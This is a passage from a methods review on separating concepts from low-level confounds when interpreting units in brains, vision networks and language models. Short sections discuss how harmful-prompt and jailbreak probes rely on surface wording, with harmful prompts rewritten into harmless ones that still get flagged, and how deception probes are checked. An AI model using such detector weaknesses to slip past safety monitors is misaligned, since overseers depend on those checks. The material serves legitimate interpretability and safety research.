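using the same $M$ and $S$ for every picture. Average brightness and overall contrast are then identical throughout the set, so neither can explain a difference in activation.

An object's shape is harder to adjust, so researchers choose suitable objects instead. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, selected 16 animals and 16 tools, half of them round and half elongated. They filtered each picture at eight orientations and four spatial frequencies, divided each of the 32 results into a 4 × 4 grid, and averaged the energy in every cell. This gave 512 numbers per picture, known as gist statistics. By this measure, a squirrel differed from a steering wheel about as much as from a turtle. Round and elongated objects did differ clearly, so the measure could detect differences in shape.

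Scrambling an image destroys the object in it but keeps some of the image's properties. Phase scrambling treats the image as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its position at random, which preserves the overall mix of spatial frequencies and orientations. Cutting the image into pieces and shuffling them keeps the parts but destroys their arrangement.

Scrambling can also add new differences between pictures. Cutting creates new edges, so in one experiment Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) drew a grey cross over both the shuffled and the intact pictures (*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*). Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues (2011) measured a set of pictures from earlier work and found more fine detail in the intact places than in the scrambled objects (*The “Parahippocampal Place Area” Responds Preferentially to High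 Spatial Frequencies*). With those pictures, a unit that merely preferred fine detail would have seemed to prefer places.

A texform is a synthetic image that keeps a photograph's texture statistics, and roughly where they occur, but in which people can't recognize the object. If a unit responds as strongly to texforms of dogs as to photographs of dogs, those statistics are enough to activate it. This is a realistic possibility, since He et al. note that curved and straight contours seem to be enough to distinguish animals from manufactured objects, even in unrecognizable pictures.

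### Dividing a unit's variance

A researcher who can't match the images can measure their low-level properties and use regression, which predicts a unit's activation from a weighted sum of other quantities. The score $R^2$ is the share of the activation's variance that the prediction accounts for. Suppose the low-level features alone reach 0.40, the label "pet" alone reaches 0.30, and both together reach 0.45. The variance then divides as follows:

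| Part | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the concept | 0.45 − 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Unique to the low-level features | 0.45 − 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Shared | 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Unexplained | 1 − 0.45 | 0.55 |

Over half of what the two predictors explain is shared, and the regressions give no reason to credit the shared part to one predictor rather than the other. Crediting it to the low-level features gives them 0.40 and the concept 0.05, while crediting it to the concept gives the concept 0.30 and the features 0.15.

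Two different units could produce these numbers. Suppose the first responds only to fur, and the amount of fur accounts for 60% of its variance. The researcher's texture measure captures two thirds of the variation in fur, and the label "pet" shares half its variation with fur. If the measure and the label are related only through fur, the measure has an $R^2$ of 0.40, the label has 0.30 and the two together have 0.45. The label has a unique share of 0.05 even though the unit doesn't respond to pets as such, because the label contains some information about fur that the texture measure misses.

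The second unit responds to how clearly a pet is visible. A yes-or-no label captures half of that variation, and the texture measure captures two thirds, because a pet that is close and well lit shows more fur. The arithmetic is the same for both units, so no analysis of these three scores can distinguish them. New pictures could distinguish them if some showed fur without a pet and others showed a pet without fur.

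With 512 gist statistics and 500 pictures, an ordinary regression can fit any activations perfectly, even random ones, so the scores should be computed on held-out pictures. The unique share also needs its own null distribution. Shuffling the labels only among pictures with similar low-level features provides one, because fur then stays about as common among the pictures labeled "pets" as it was before.

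### Fine detail, right angles and the brain's scene area

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether low-level image properties explain why the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a region of the human brain, responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. Rajimehr and colleagues found by accident that a computer-generated cube activated the region more than a sphere did. The cube's sharp edges and corners add high spatial frequencies.

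They then showed people flickering checkerboards, which are neither places nor objects, and found that those with only fine detail activated the PPA. Removing the coarse and medium detail from photographs of faces nearly doubled the PPA's response to them, making the response as strong as the one to photographs of places. The filtered faces had only about a quarter of the original contrast, so higher contrast can't explain the increase. Since ordinary pictures of places contain more fine detail than pictures of faces, a preference for fine detail could produce at least some of the apparent preference for scenes.

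Rajimehr and colleagues suggested that fine detail might eventually explain the whole response, or that the region might process places and favour fine detail because it reveals edges, such as those of branches that a climbing primate has to grasp. They saw no easy way to measure whether "placeness" or spatial frequency matters more, because the two have no common scale.

Bryan, Julian and Epstein (2016), in *Rectilinear Edge Selectivity Is Insufficient to Explain the Category Selectivity*, tested a related proposal, that the PPA responds to right angles. In their first experiment, arrays of squares activated it more than arrays of circles. In the second, they used scenes and faces with equal amounts of right-angled edges, and matched luminance, contrast and the area each picture covered. The PPA still responded far more to scenes. Pictures with many right angles did not produce a stronger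 response overall, and among the scenes they produced a weaker one.

As a check on the matching in the second experiment, Bryan and colleagues also measured responses in early visual cortex, which processes simple features. It responded more to the scenes than to the faces, so the two sets must still have differed in some low-level way. In the third experiment, they rebuilt the pictures from square blocks, which increased the right angles, or round dots, which reduced them. This time the PPA showed a preference for scenes, but early visual cortex did not.

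The experiments had only eight to fifteen participants, and all their natural scenes were outdoors, but they are still strong evidence against right angles as the main explanation. They provide less evidence about fine detail, because Bryan and colleagues didn't match the pictures on spatial frequency.

He and colleagues used their matched pictures of animals and tools to test other brain regions. They first used a separate set of ordinary pictures to find regions that responded more to animals or more to tools, then measured how those regions responded to the matched set in 20 people. All four animal regions still responded more to animals, and both tool regions to tools, whether the pictures contained only coarse or only fine detail. A second group of 20 people gave similar results. But gist statistics average over large parts of a picture, so the animals and tools may still have differed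 in small curves or surface texture.

### What face cells encode

Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, known as face cells, fire more for faces than for other objects. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* cites early studies in which such cells showed virtually no response to textures, gratings, bars and coloured edges. Any one of these patterns is therefore unlikely to explain the response to faces, but the cells might still be responding to several simple features together.

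Colour is also a poor explanation for face selectivity, because face cells share their colour bias with neighbouring cells that don't prefer faces. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports that both groups respond more to warm colours.

Sharma and colleagues looked for something between simple patterns and whole faces. They showed eight macaques 100 photographs of objects in which people see an illusory face, and 100 photographs of the same kinds of object without the illusion. For each recording site they computed

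$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{face-like}} - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma}$$

which is the difference between the two average responses in units of their standard deviation. Sites that preferred real faces also preferred the face-like objects, with an average $d'$ of 0.30 in the central part of the region and 0.53 in the anterior part.

The researchers then shuffled the quarters of each picture, or showed only the quarters containing the "eyes". The table gives the share of the original $d'$ that remained, and the same measure for people's ratings of how easily they could see a face. For the shuffled pictures, the ratings come from people who said they never rearranged the quarters in their heads.

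| Measure | Quarters shuffled | "Eye" quarters only |
|---|---|---|
| Central sites | 37% | 75% |
| Anterior sites | 57% | 78% |
| People's ratings | 15% | 16% |

People relied on the arrangement of the parts to see a face, but the cells responded mostly to the parts that served as eyes. Shuffling the parts also reduced the cells' preference, but it had a similar effect on sites that didn't prefer faces, especially in the anterior region. The loss of a facial layout therefore explains little of the reduction. This result weakens the claim that these cells respond to the face a person sees, though an eye-like part is still more complex than brightness or colour.

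In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used synthetic images instead. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted the input to an image generator to make a neuron fire more, and the resulting images activated face cells as strongly as photographs of faces. Yet only 4% of people's descriptions of these images were "face". The most common description was "monkey", at 14%.

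The generator might have been bad at drawing faces. To check, Bardon and colleagues had it reproduce photographs of faces as closely as it could, and people usually described those images as a face, a man or a woman. People's descriptions still leave some doubt, since a picture that reminds them of a monkey may well contain something face-like. But the experiment does show that neurons can fire strongly to images that people don't readily call a face.

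Neither result means that face cells respond to simple properties. Vinken, Prince and colleagues found in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* that a cell's responses to hundreds of objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape didn't account for this relationship, but features from artificial networks trained to recognize general objects did. On this view, a face cell responds to a combination of general object features that are abundant in faces.

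Newer evidence suggests that what face cells encode changes within a fraction of a second. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For each cell, they used AlexNet to fit one direction that predicted its responses to faces and another for its responses to objects. The two directions were similar at first, but after about 100 milliseconds the face direction changed. In one group of face cells, 62% of the cells reversed their preferences along the two main dimensions. The cells also began to respond to details that distinguish one face from another.

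The fitting procedure might have produced two different directions for any cell, so the researchers also applied it to AlexNet units, each of which has a single direction by construction. The two fitted directions were correlated for these units, as expected. The general object code described by Vinken and colleagues may therefore apply to the early response, and a face-specific code to the later one. A unit in an ordinary image classifier has only one activation per picture, so it can't switch from one code to another.

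### How often researchers apply these controls to artificial networks

Results from brains don't necessarily hold for artificial units. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* ranked categories by how strongly they engaged selective features in human visual cortex and in deep networks, and found that the two rankings agreed only moderately.

Studies that label artificial units don't routinely control for low-level image properties. The two-list format that Oikarinen and colleagues found in 19 published studies has no third list for brightness or texture values. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) scores artificial units for faces, tools and scenes with a $d'$ much like the one above. That formula has no low-level term either, so any control has to come from the choice of images.

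Some methods partly control for low-level properties. Network Dissection includes colours and textures among its candidate labels, so "furry" could match a unit better than "dog". But finding the better label doesn't show whether the unit would still respond to dogs if their fur were the same as everything else's.

Texture is a plausible alternative explanation even in the early layers of a network. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) compared artificial units with neurons in V2, an early visual area that is selective for textures. The first layer of every network tested matched the V2 data poorly, but units in somewhat later layers showed some compatibility with it. For the dog-head channel that Olah and colleagues examined, fur texture was also a better explanation than eyes. Low-level properties may also explain face units in untrained networks.

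A researcher can run these controls on an artificial network in minutes, using grey, blurred, shifted and resized copies of thousands of pictures. The network's first layer can also serve the same purpose as early visual cortex did for Bryan and colleagues. If the layer's average activations predict which pictures activate the "pet" unit, the matched sets probably still differ in some simple image property.

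Altered pictures may lower a unit's activation only because they look unlike the training data. The researcher should alter the control pictures in the same way and compare the gap in activation between the two sets, as Sharma and colleagues did. If the network can no longer recognize the pets in the altered pictures, a unit's failure to activate is weak evidence about what that unit encodes.

### When a control removes the concept

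The main objection to these controls is that they can remove the concept itself. For "striped", the texture is the concept, so a picture with matched texture statistics is just as striped as the original. Fur, paws and whiskers are also part of what makes an animal look like a cat. If a researcher matches all of them, the unit's failure to respond doesn't show whether it encodes "cat".

Regression has the same problem in an extreme form. Every unit in an image classifier computes its activation from the pixels, so a flexible enough function of the pixels would explain all of the unit's variance and leave none for a concept to explain, even if the unit were a perfect dog detector. A low-level baseline is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts it to simple properties.

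Features from a trained network usually contain too much category information to isolate the effect of low-level image properties. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner et al., 2025) recorded neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus while people looked at 500 pictures from 50 categories. Of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories, 45 preferred categories that were close together in ResNet's feature space. This links the neurons' preferences to visual similarity, but ResNet was trained to recognize objects, so its features already contain much of the information in the category labels.

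Pictures are more informative when their features and label disagree. One picture labeled "apple" showed an indoor scene with pictures of apples, and ResNet's features placed it among the chairs. A neuron that preferred chairs also responded to this picture. One example isn't conclusive, but it helps distinguish a response to the features from a response to the labeled category, which the rest of the dataset confounds.

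Bryan and colleagues gave several reasons why a scene region's preference for a simple feature doesn't show that the region encodes only that feature. An array of squares may activate the region because it looks more like a scene than an array of circles does. The region may also respond to combinations of features that define a scene, or respond to a scene even after its simple features change. These are fair objections to an inference from squares alone, but researchers still need to test the feature, because each explanation predicts that the region will respond more to scenes even when the feature is equal.

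### Deciding between the feature and the concept

The researcher should fix the list of rival properties before looking at the results. A property belongs on it if it differs between pictures with and without the concept and also predicts the unit's activation. For each serious rival, the most useful test varies the property and the concept separately:

| Picture | Unit for fur | Unit for pets | Unit that needs both |
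|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired cat | active | active | active |
| Hairless cat | inactive | active | inactive |
| Fur coat | active | inactive | inactive |
| Bicycle | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Real units will often fall between these columns. Suppose the average activations for many pictures of each kind are 4, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, from top to bottom. Pets raise the average activation by 2.5, from (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 to (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. Fur raises it by only 1. The unit responds mainly to pets, though more strongly to furry ones, and its explanation should mention both. If fur raised the activation by 2.5 and pets by 1, "fur" would be the better label.

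Before running the test, the researcher should also check that people can still recognize the pets in the matched pictures and that the rival property is equal. If matching fur makes the pets unrecognizable, the concept and the property are too closely tied for this test. The researcher should then use the narrower explanation, such as "fur-like texture", or say that the evidence doesn't distinguish the two.

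An object's surroundings can also affect a unit's response. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that some face cells responded more to an ordinary object when it appeared above a body, where a face would normally be. Similarly, a unit that responds to pets might respond to a fur coat because the coat is lying in a dog basket. Photographing the coats and the cats against the same set of backgrounds would control for this.

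## Ruling out words and phrases that accompany a concept in text

When a unit in a language model seems to encode a concept, the simplest alternative explanation is usually that it detects a word. To find a unit that encodes reasoning or anger, researchers typically collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't, then look for units that are more active on the first set. But the two sets also differ in wording, style, length and source. Worked solutions to maths problems, for example, contain "wait", "let me check" and digits more often than web pages do, and they may all come from one or two language models. A unit that detects any of these differences will appear to encode reasoning.

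### Choosing "reasoning features" by contrast

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such differences explain the "reasoning features" that several groups had found with sparse autoencoders. They first selected candidates in the usual way, by comparing each latent's activations on reasoning texts and ordinary texts. The reasoning texts came from either s1K, a set of hard maths problems with step-by-step solutions, or General Inquiry, which covers everyday and scientific questions. The ordinary texts came from The Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, which, like the $d'$ for face cells, measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and kept the top 100.

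They did this for 22 configurations, most of which differed in model, layer or reasoning dataset. In the 14 main ones, the candidates had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. However, in the Gemma 3 models, s1K and General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. Different kinds of reasoning might use different latents, but we would also expect so little overlap if many candidates detected the quirks of a particular dataset.

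### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which the latent was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts, usually three tokens per text, and compared the activations with those for 500 ordinary texts without the insertion. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting common two-word sequences. The method with the largest significant effect determined the latent's class. Pooling the 1,400 candidates from the main configurations gives these shares:

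| Class | Largest d after insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates across the 14 main configurations. Including the other eight configurations, which used older models or different ranking methods, widens the range to between 43% and 96%.

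Ma and colleagues report no control with random tokens, which is the main gap in this experiment. Inserting anything into a text disrupts it, and the disruption alone might raise some activations. In one configuration, putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of latents, and the start of a text is an unusual position for a language model. Inserting random tokens by the same eight methods would show how much of the effect depends on which tokens are inserted. Tokens that strongly activate a different latent would be a better control, because they are just as typical of reasoning texts.

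Using the strongest of eight methods inflates the count only slightly through chance. With 500 texts in each group, chance differences in d have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of eight methods would exceed 0.2 by chance for fewer than 1 in 100 latents. But if insertion has a real side effect, taking the maximum selects the method for which that effect is largest.

The lowest threshold, a d of 0.2, is also lenient. If activations followed a normal distribution, a text with inserted tokens would have a higher activation than one without them only 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, and 71% of the time at 0.8. Without the weakly token-driven latents, the overall share is still 56%, down from 74%.

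Even a large effect doesn't prove that the words fully explain a latent. In the one configuration with published raw activations, inserting the words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 measured on reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts. A phrase like "wait, let me check" also makes reasoning more likely to follow, so a latent that tracked reasoning itself might become more active after it.

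### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent latents went through a second test. Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a latent's strongest tokens and examples, and had it propose what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text:

- **False positives:** ordinary text with the proposed pattern but no reasoning. The latent's activation had to exceed half its maximum on the reasoning texts.
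- **False negatives:** paraphrases of the reasoning texts that activated the latent most. The activation had to stay below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind in each of up to ten rounds, stopping once three of each kind had worked. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a latent had to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on ordinary text containing typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when the reasoning was paraphrased. None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations met these criteria, nor did any in the additional configurations.

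One latent detects the phrase "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 whether the rest of the sentence planned a calculation or described wiping a table. When Gemini rewrote a calculation about marbles without that phrase, the latent was almost inactive. For this latent, "a first-person statement of the next step" is clearly a better explanation than "reasoning".

Other examples are less convincing. The supposedly non-reasoning texts include someone working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf and which car tyre looks low, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were meant to preserve. One original text contained a plan for approaching a question about ethics in AI, but its paraphrase only asserted that the risks are greatest during data collection. The rule for accepting a paraphrase was based only on its activation, not on whether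 it still contained the reasoning, so a paraphrase could remove the concept along with the words that accompany it.

The criteria are strict, since a latent that responded correctly to 47 of 50 texts could still yield three counterexamples. This matters less in practice because 75% of the 153 latents with published round counts needed only one or two rounds, which means at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind had succeeded. A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues don't report running the procedure on any latent whose meaning was already well established, so nobody knows whether a good feature would pass.

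They also amplified three latents in one model and measured its accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons and did not change in the sixth. This is weak evidence about reasoning because a large change to the activations could damage performance regardless of what the latent encodes.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by contrast. A latent might respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or the information might be spread over many latents. They recommend treating a difference between two corpora as a hypothesis to test.

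### Why a sparsity penalty might favour phrases

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect phrase detectors. Suppose an activation has two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", that always lies along the same direction. The other is the varied content of the reasoning, spread evenly over many directions. An autoencoder trained with a common type of sparsity penalty pays a cost for every latent it uses. In their simplified model, the best value for latent $i$ is

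$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the size of the activation along that latent's direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Each component shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and anything smaller than that disappears.

Suppose $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The penalty then shrinks a word cue of size 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its squared size. If the varied content also has a total size of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, a typical component is only 0.1. Most of these components become zero, and on average only about 1% of the content's total squared size remains.

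The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model had one direction for "working through a problem", the formula would preserve it just as well as it preserves "wait". The mathematics therefore explains how phrase detectors could arise, but it can't show that a particular latent is one. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

### Predicting activations from single words

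A simple null model for a unit in a language model is a lookup table with one number per token. The researcher computes the unit's average activation on each token in one set of documents, then uses these averages to predict its activations in another set. If the predictions are nearly perfect, context can improve them very little. For example, if the unit's activation on "wait" were 8 in both "wait, that's wrong" and "wait for the bus", the table would predict both correctly. If it were 8 in the first phrase and 0 in the second, the table would predict the same value between 0 and 8 for both.

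Ma and colleagues also measured the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. This share exceeded one half for 30% to 78% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. It doesn't always agree with the insertion test, because a latent can be active on many words and still respond strongly to three of them. The configuration with the lowest average share, 0.40, was among those where inserted tokens activated 90% of the candidates. The share also needs its own baseline, because a latent's activation can concentrate on single tokens even in randomized models.

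### Counting words in whole texts

When a unit gives one value per text, the equivalent baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs but not the word order. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) compared probes with a bag-of-words classifier that counted single words and two-word phrases. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and a linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space. Lee and Kondor trained their probes on one language model and transferred them to a smaller one, Qwen2.5-3B, without using any labels from the smaller model.

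They then made the test harder in two ways. In one version, they removed every test example that contained any of the 50 words most useful to the word counter. In the other, they chose positive and negative examples with similar vocabularies. Each cell gives the AUC for word counts, then for activations:

| Concept | Ordinary test | Keywords removed | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.97 |
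| Toxicity | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Content moderation | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.98 / 0.93 | – | 0.83 / 0.78 |

The sentiment result held up after the removal of words chosen for their value to the word counter. The word counter fell to 0.70, as expected, but the probe barely changed. If the probe had relied on the same words, its performance should have fallen too. The vocabulary matching is less informative for sentiment, because the word counter still reached 0.83.

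The tests did not support a direction for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. Every positive test example contained at least one of the 50 keywords, so removing examples with keywords left no positive examples to test. Word counts also outperformed the activations in both remaining comparisons. A jailbreaking direction might still exist, but this dataset can't distinguish it from a detector of typical jailbreak vocabulary.

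### Harmful requests and how to make bread

A probe can tie with a word counter without relying on words, because both may score near the maximum on an easy dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether their probes relied on words. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy, and a word-and-phrase counter usually exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets they retested.

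The probes had evidently learned the form of the requests. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. They detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two sets not used in training.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes capture shallow patterns instead of harmfulness. That is right for the directions they trained, but their training data contrasted harmful questions with general instructions and included no harmless questions of the same form, so detecting harmfulness itself would have done little to help separate the two classes. Adding such matched negatives to the training data would test whether the model has a better direction. A later study of malicious prompts, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), used a stricter evaluation, testing each probe only on benchmarks absent from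 its training. Under those conditions, appending an instruction to classify the prompt consistently improved detection.

### Emotion without emotion words

A probe for anger trained on sentences like "I am furious" may detect only the word "furious". To avoid this, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short stories for *Whether, Not Which* that convey an emotion through events alone, and 96 neutral controls. In six language models, probes separated emotional from neutral stories with an AUC of at least 0.999. Identifying which of eight emotions a story conveyed was harder. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.99, which is 1% to 7% lower than for texts with emotion words.

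The probe might have detected vivid writing, so Keeman also tested it on 24 detailed but unemotional descriptions. On average, it gave them a 0.04 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories. This rules out both emotion words and vividness as the main explanation.

Matched texts can still differ in other ways. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the set to 192 matched pairs. In one pair, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, while in the control he reads a routine statement for the same fund. The texts are almost equally long, at 82 and 81 words, but the emotional version has eight sentences and the neutral one has six. The emotional version ends with several very short sentences as he picks up the phone and puts it down. A unit sensitive to sentence length could distinguish the two texts.

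Keeman also checked the stories with VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a list of words. The published statistics imply that a random emotional story scored lower than a random neutral one about 69% of the time. A neural classifier that takes context into account did not do much better, giving the emotional story the higher emotion score about 73% of the time. None of the words in the stories that VADER scores strongly was the name of an emotion, but they included "wrong", "death" and "died". The matching therefore removed emotion words but not all the words that accompany emotional events. Because VADER's list is fixed, a word counter trained on some of the pairs and tested on others would be a stronger baseline.

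Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used much tighter comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built directions for 171 emotions from stories written by the model, and removed components that also varied strongly in neutral text. They then tested minimal pairs, which are texts that differ as little as possible apart from the concept. In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion activations changed with the dose.

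Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model's reply. That token is identical in every prompt, so a lookup table based on the current token would predict the same activation each time. A response to large numbers could still explain the result for a single template, but templates in which a larger number is good news can rule that out. They still expect their directions to contain some confounds from the stories used to build them.

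### Truth and deception

Deception is harder to isolate because there is no short list of words to remove. *Caught in the Act* (2025) describes two checks on its deception probes. One repeatedly removes the direction a probe has found and trains a new probe, to estimate how many directions carry the signal. The other uses gradients to show what information contributes to the classification. The gradients could reveal that a probe relies on a suspicious word, but the number of directions can't, because a writing style may have as many directions as deception does.

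A probe for truth might memorize which words appeared in true statements. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) guards against this by testing probes on topics left out of their training, so a probe that had memorized facts about cities would have to classify statements about something else. The probe could still rely on words that are common to all topics.

Balancing the words within each topic is a stronger control. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" are true, while "Paris is in Spain" and "Madrid is in France" are false. Each word occurs equally often in the true and false statements. A classifier that adds up a score for each word must therefore give the two true statements the same total as the two false ones, so it can't score both true statements above both false ones. A unit could still detect that "Paris" and "France" often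 appear together. Adding "not" to all four sentences tests for this, because it reverses which ones are true but leaves the pairs of names unchanged.

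## Comparing the neuron with random directions and random dictionaries

The controls for colour and vocabulary change the inputs, but a researcher can also keep the inputs and replace the neuron with an arbitrary direction in the same layer, which serves as the null model. If most directions in the layer match "pet" as well as the pet neuron does, its score reflects the layer as a whole or a lenient scoring method, and there is no reason to single out that neuron.

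### Drawing the directions

The simplest method gives each neuron a random weight from a normal distribution, then divides the weights by the length of the whole vector:

$$w = \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

This makes every direction equally likely. If $x$ is the vector of the layer's activations on some input, the direction's activation is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$.

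The researcher can also match the directions to the activations by drawing $g$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ instead, where $\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the activations. This matrix records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, with half the variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly. On average, that direction makes up 1% of the squared length of a uniform draw, but about a third of the squared length of a matched one.

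The choice of random baseline can change a conclusion. Sparse autoencoders' errors had seemed to disrupt a language model's output unusually badly, but Lee (2024) found that they no longer looked unusual compared with a better random baseline that took the covariance into account.

The researcher should also treat the random directions the same way as the neuron. For example, many networks set a neuron's negative values to zero, so the researcher should do the same to the projections onto each random direction.

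The number of random directions searched also has to match the number of neurons searched. Suppose neurons and random directions are equally interpretable, and a researcher picks the best of 256 neurons. That neuron will beat a single random direction 256 times out of 257, which would look like strong evidence that neurons are more interpretable. It will beat the best of 256 random directions only half the time.

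### Rotating a whole layer

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated individual neurons with those that most activated random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron's images shared a round lower stroke, and one random direction's images shared either a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. Judging by eye, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons.

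Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took that conclusion as their default hypothesis and tested it on AlexNet, trained this time to classify scenes:

1. For each of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, mark the image regions where the activation is in the channel's top 0.5%.
2. Compare these regions with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to objects and scenes.
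3. Call the channel a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.
4. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector.
5. Apply a random rotation $Q$ to the layer, which replaces the 256 channels with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, and repeat the count.

The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. The rotation produces the same number of directions as there were channels, so neither set has more chances to match a concept.

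Rotation also preserves all the layer's information. If the rest of the network computes $g(x)$ from the original activations, a network that computes $g(Q^\top r)$ from the rotated activations $r = Qx$ gives the same outputs. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that after retraining the network's top layers, accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The drop in detectors also recurred over ten repeats, in both a scene classifier and an object classifier.

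The 80% figure measures the drop in the number of distinct concepts detected, not the share of directions that stopped matching a concept. If 50 rotated directions all matched "sky", they would count as one concept. The threshold for a detector is also low. When a concept covers 0.5% of the image area, a channel reaches an IoU of 0.04 if only about 8% of its active region contains the concept. The experiment is good evidence that AlexNet's channels match nameable concepts better than random directions do, though many of those channels may be poor detectors.

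### Why the two experiments disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while Bau and colleagues scored the whole dataset. In the journal version, the best rotated direction for "head" had top image patches that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the dataset was lower than those patches suggested. The BERT study found the same weakness in text, where the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons.

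The experiments also used different standards for calling a unit meaningful. A person can accept "a straight upper stroke or a round lower one" as a description, but Bau and colleagues compared each unit with one label at a time. A direction that mixes two concepts can therefore look meaningful to a person without matching any single label well.

The choice of network is a less likely explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues also made their comparison on an AlexNet trained to classify objects, and the drop in detectors occurred in an object classifier too. The "head" example shows that the method of judging can explain at least part of the disagreement. The whole-dataset score is better evidence that a neuron encodes a concept.

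### Automated scores for random directions

In language models, the answer depends on which part of the model the researcher examines. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied the residual stream of a small model. This is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They used the automated interpretability score on 150 units of each kind:

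- latents of a sparse autoencoder
- single coordinates of the residual stream
- random directions
- directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds where the activations vary most
- directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for activations that are as far from a normal distribution as possible

The coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. This fits the model's design, because no operation sets each coordinate's negative values to zero, as happens to neurons inside a layer, so training is less likely to give single coordinates a meaning. The latents scored much higher than random directions in the early layers, but they only matched ICA in layer 4 and were hardly better than the baselines in the last layer. Many individual latents also had poor explanations. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

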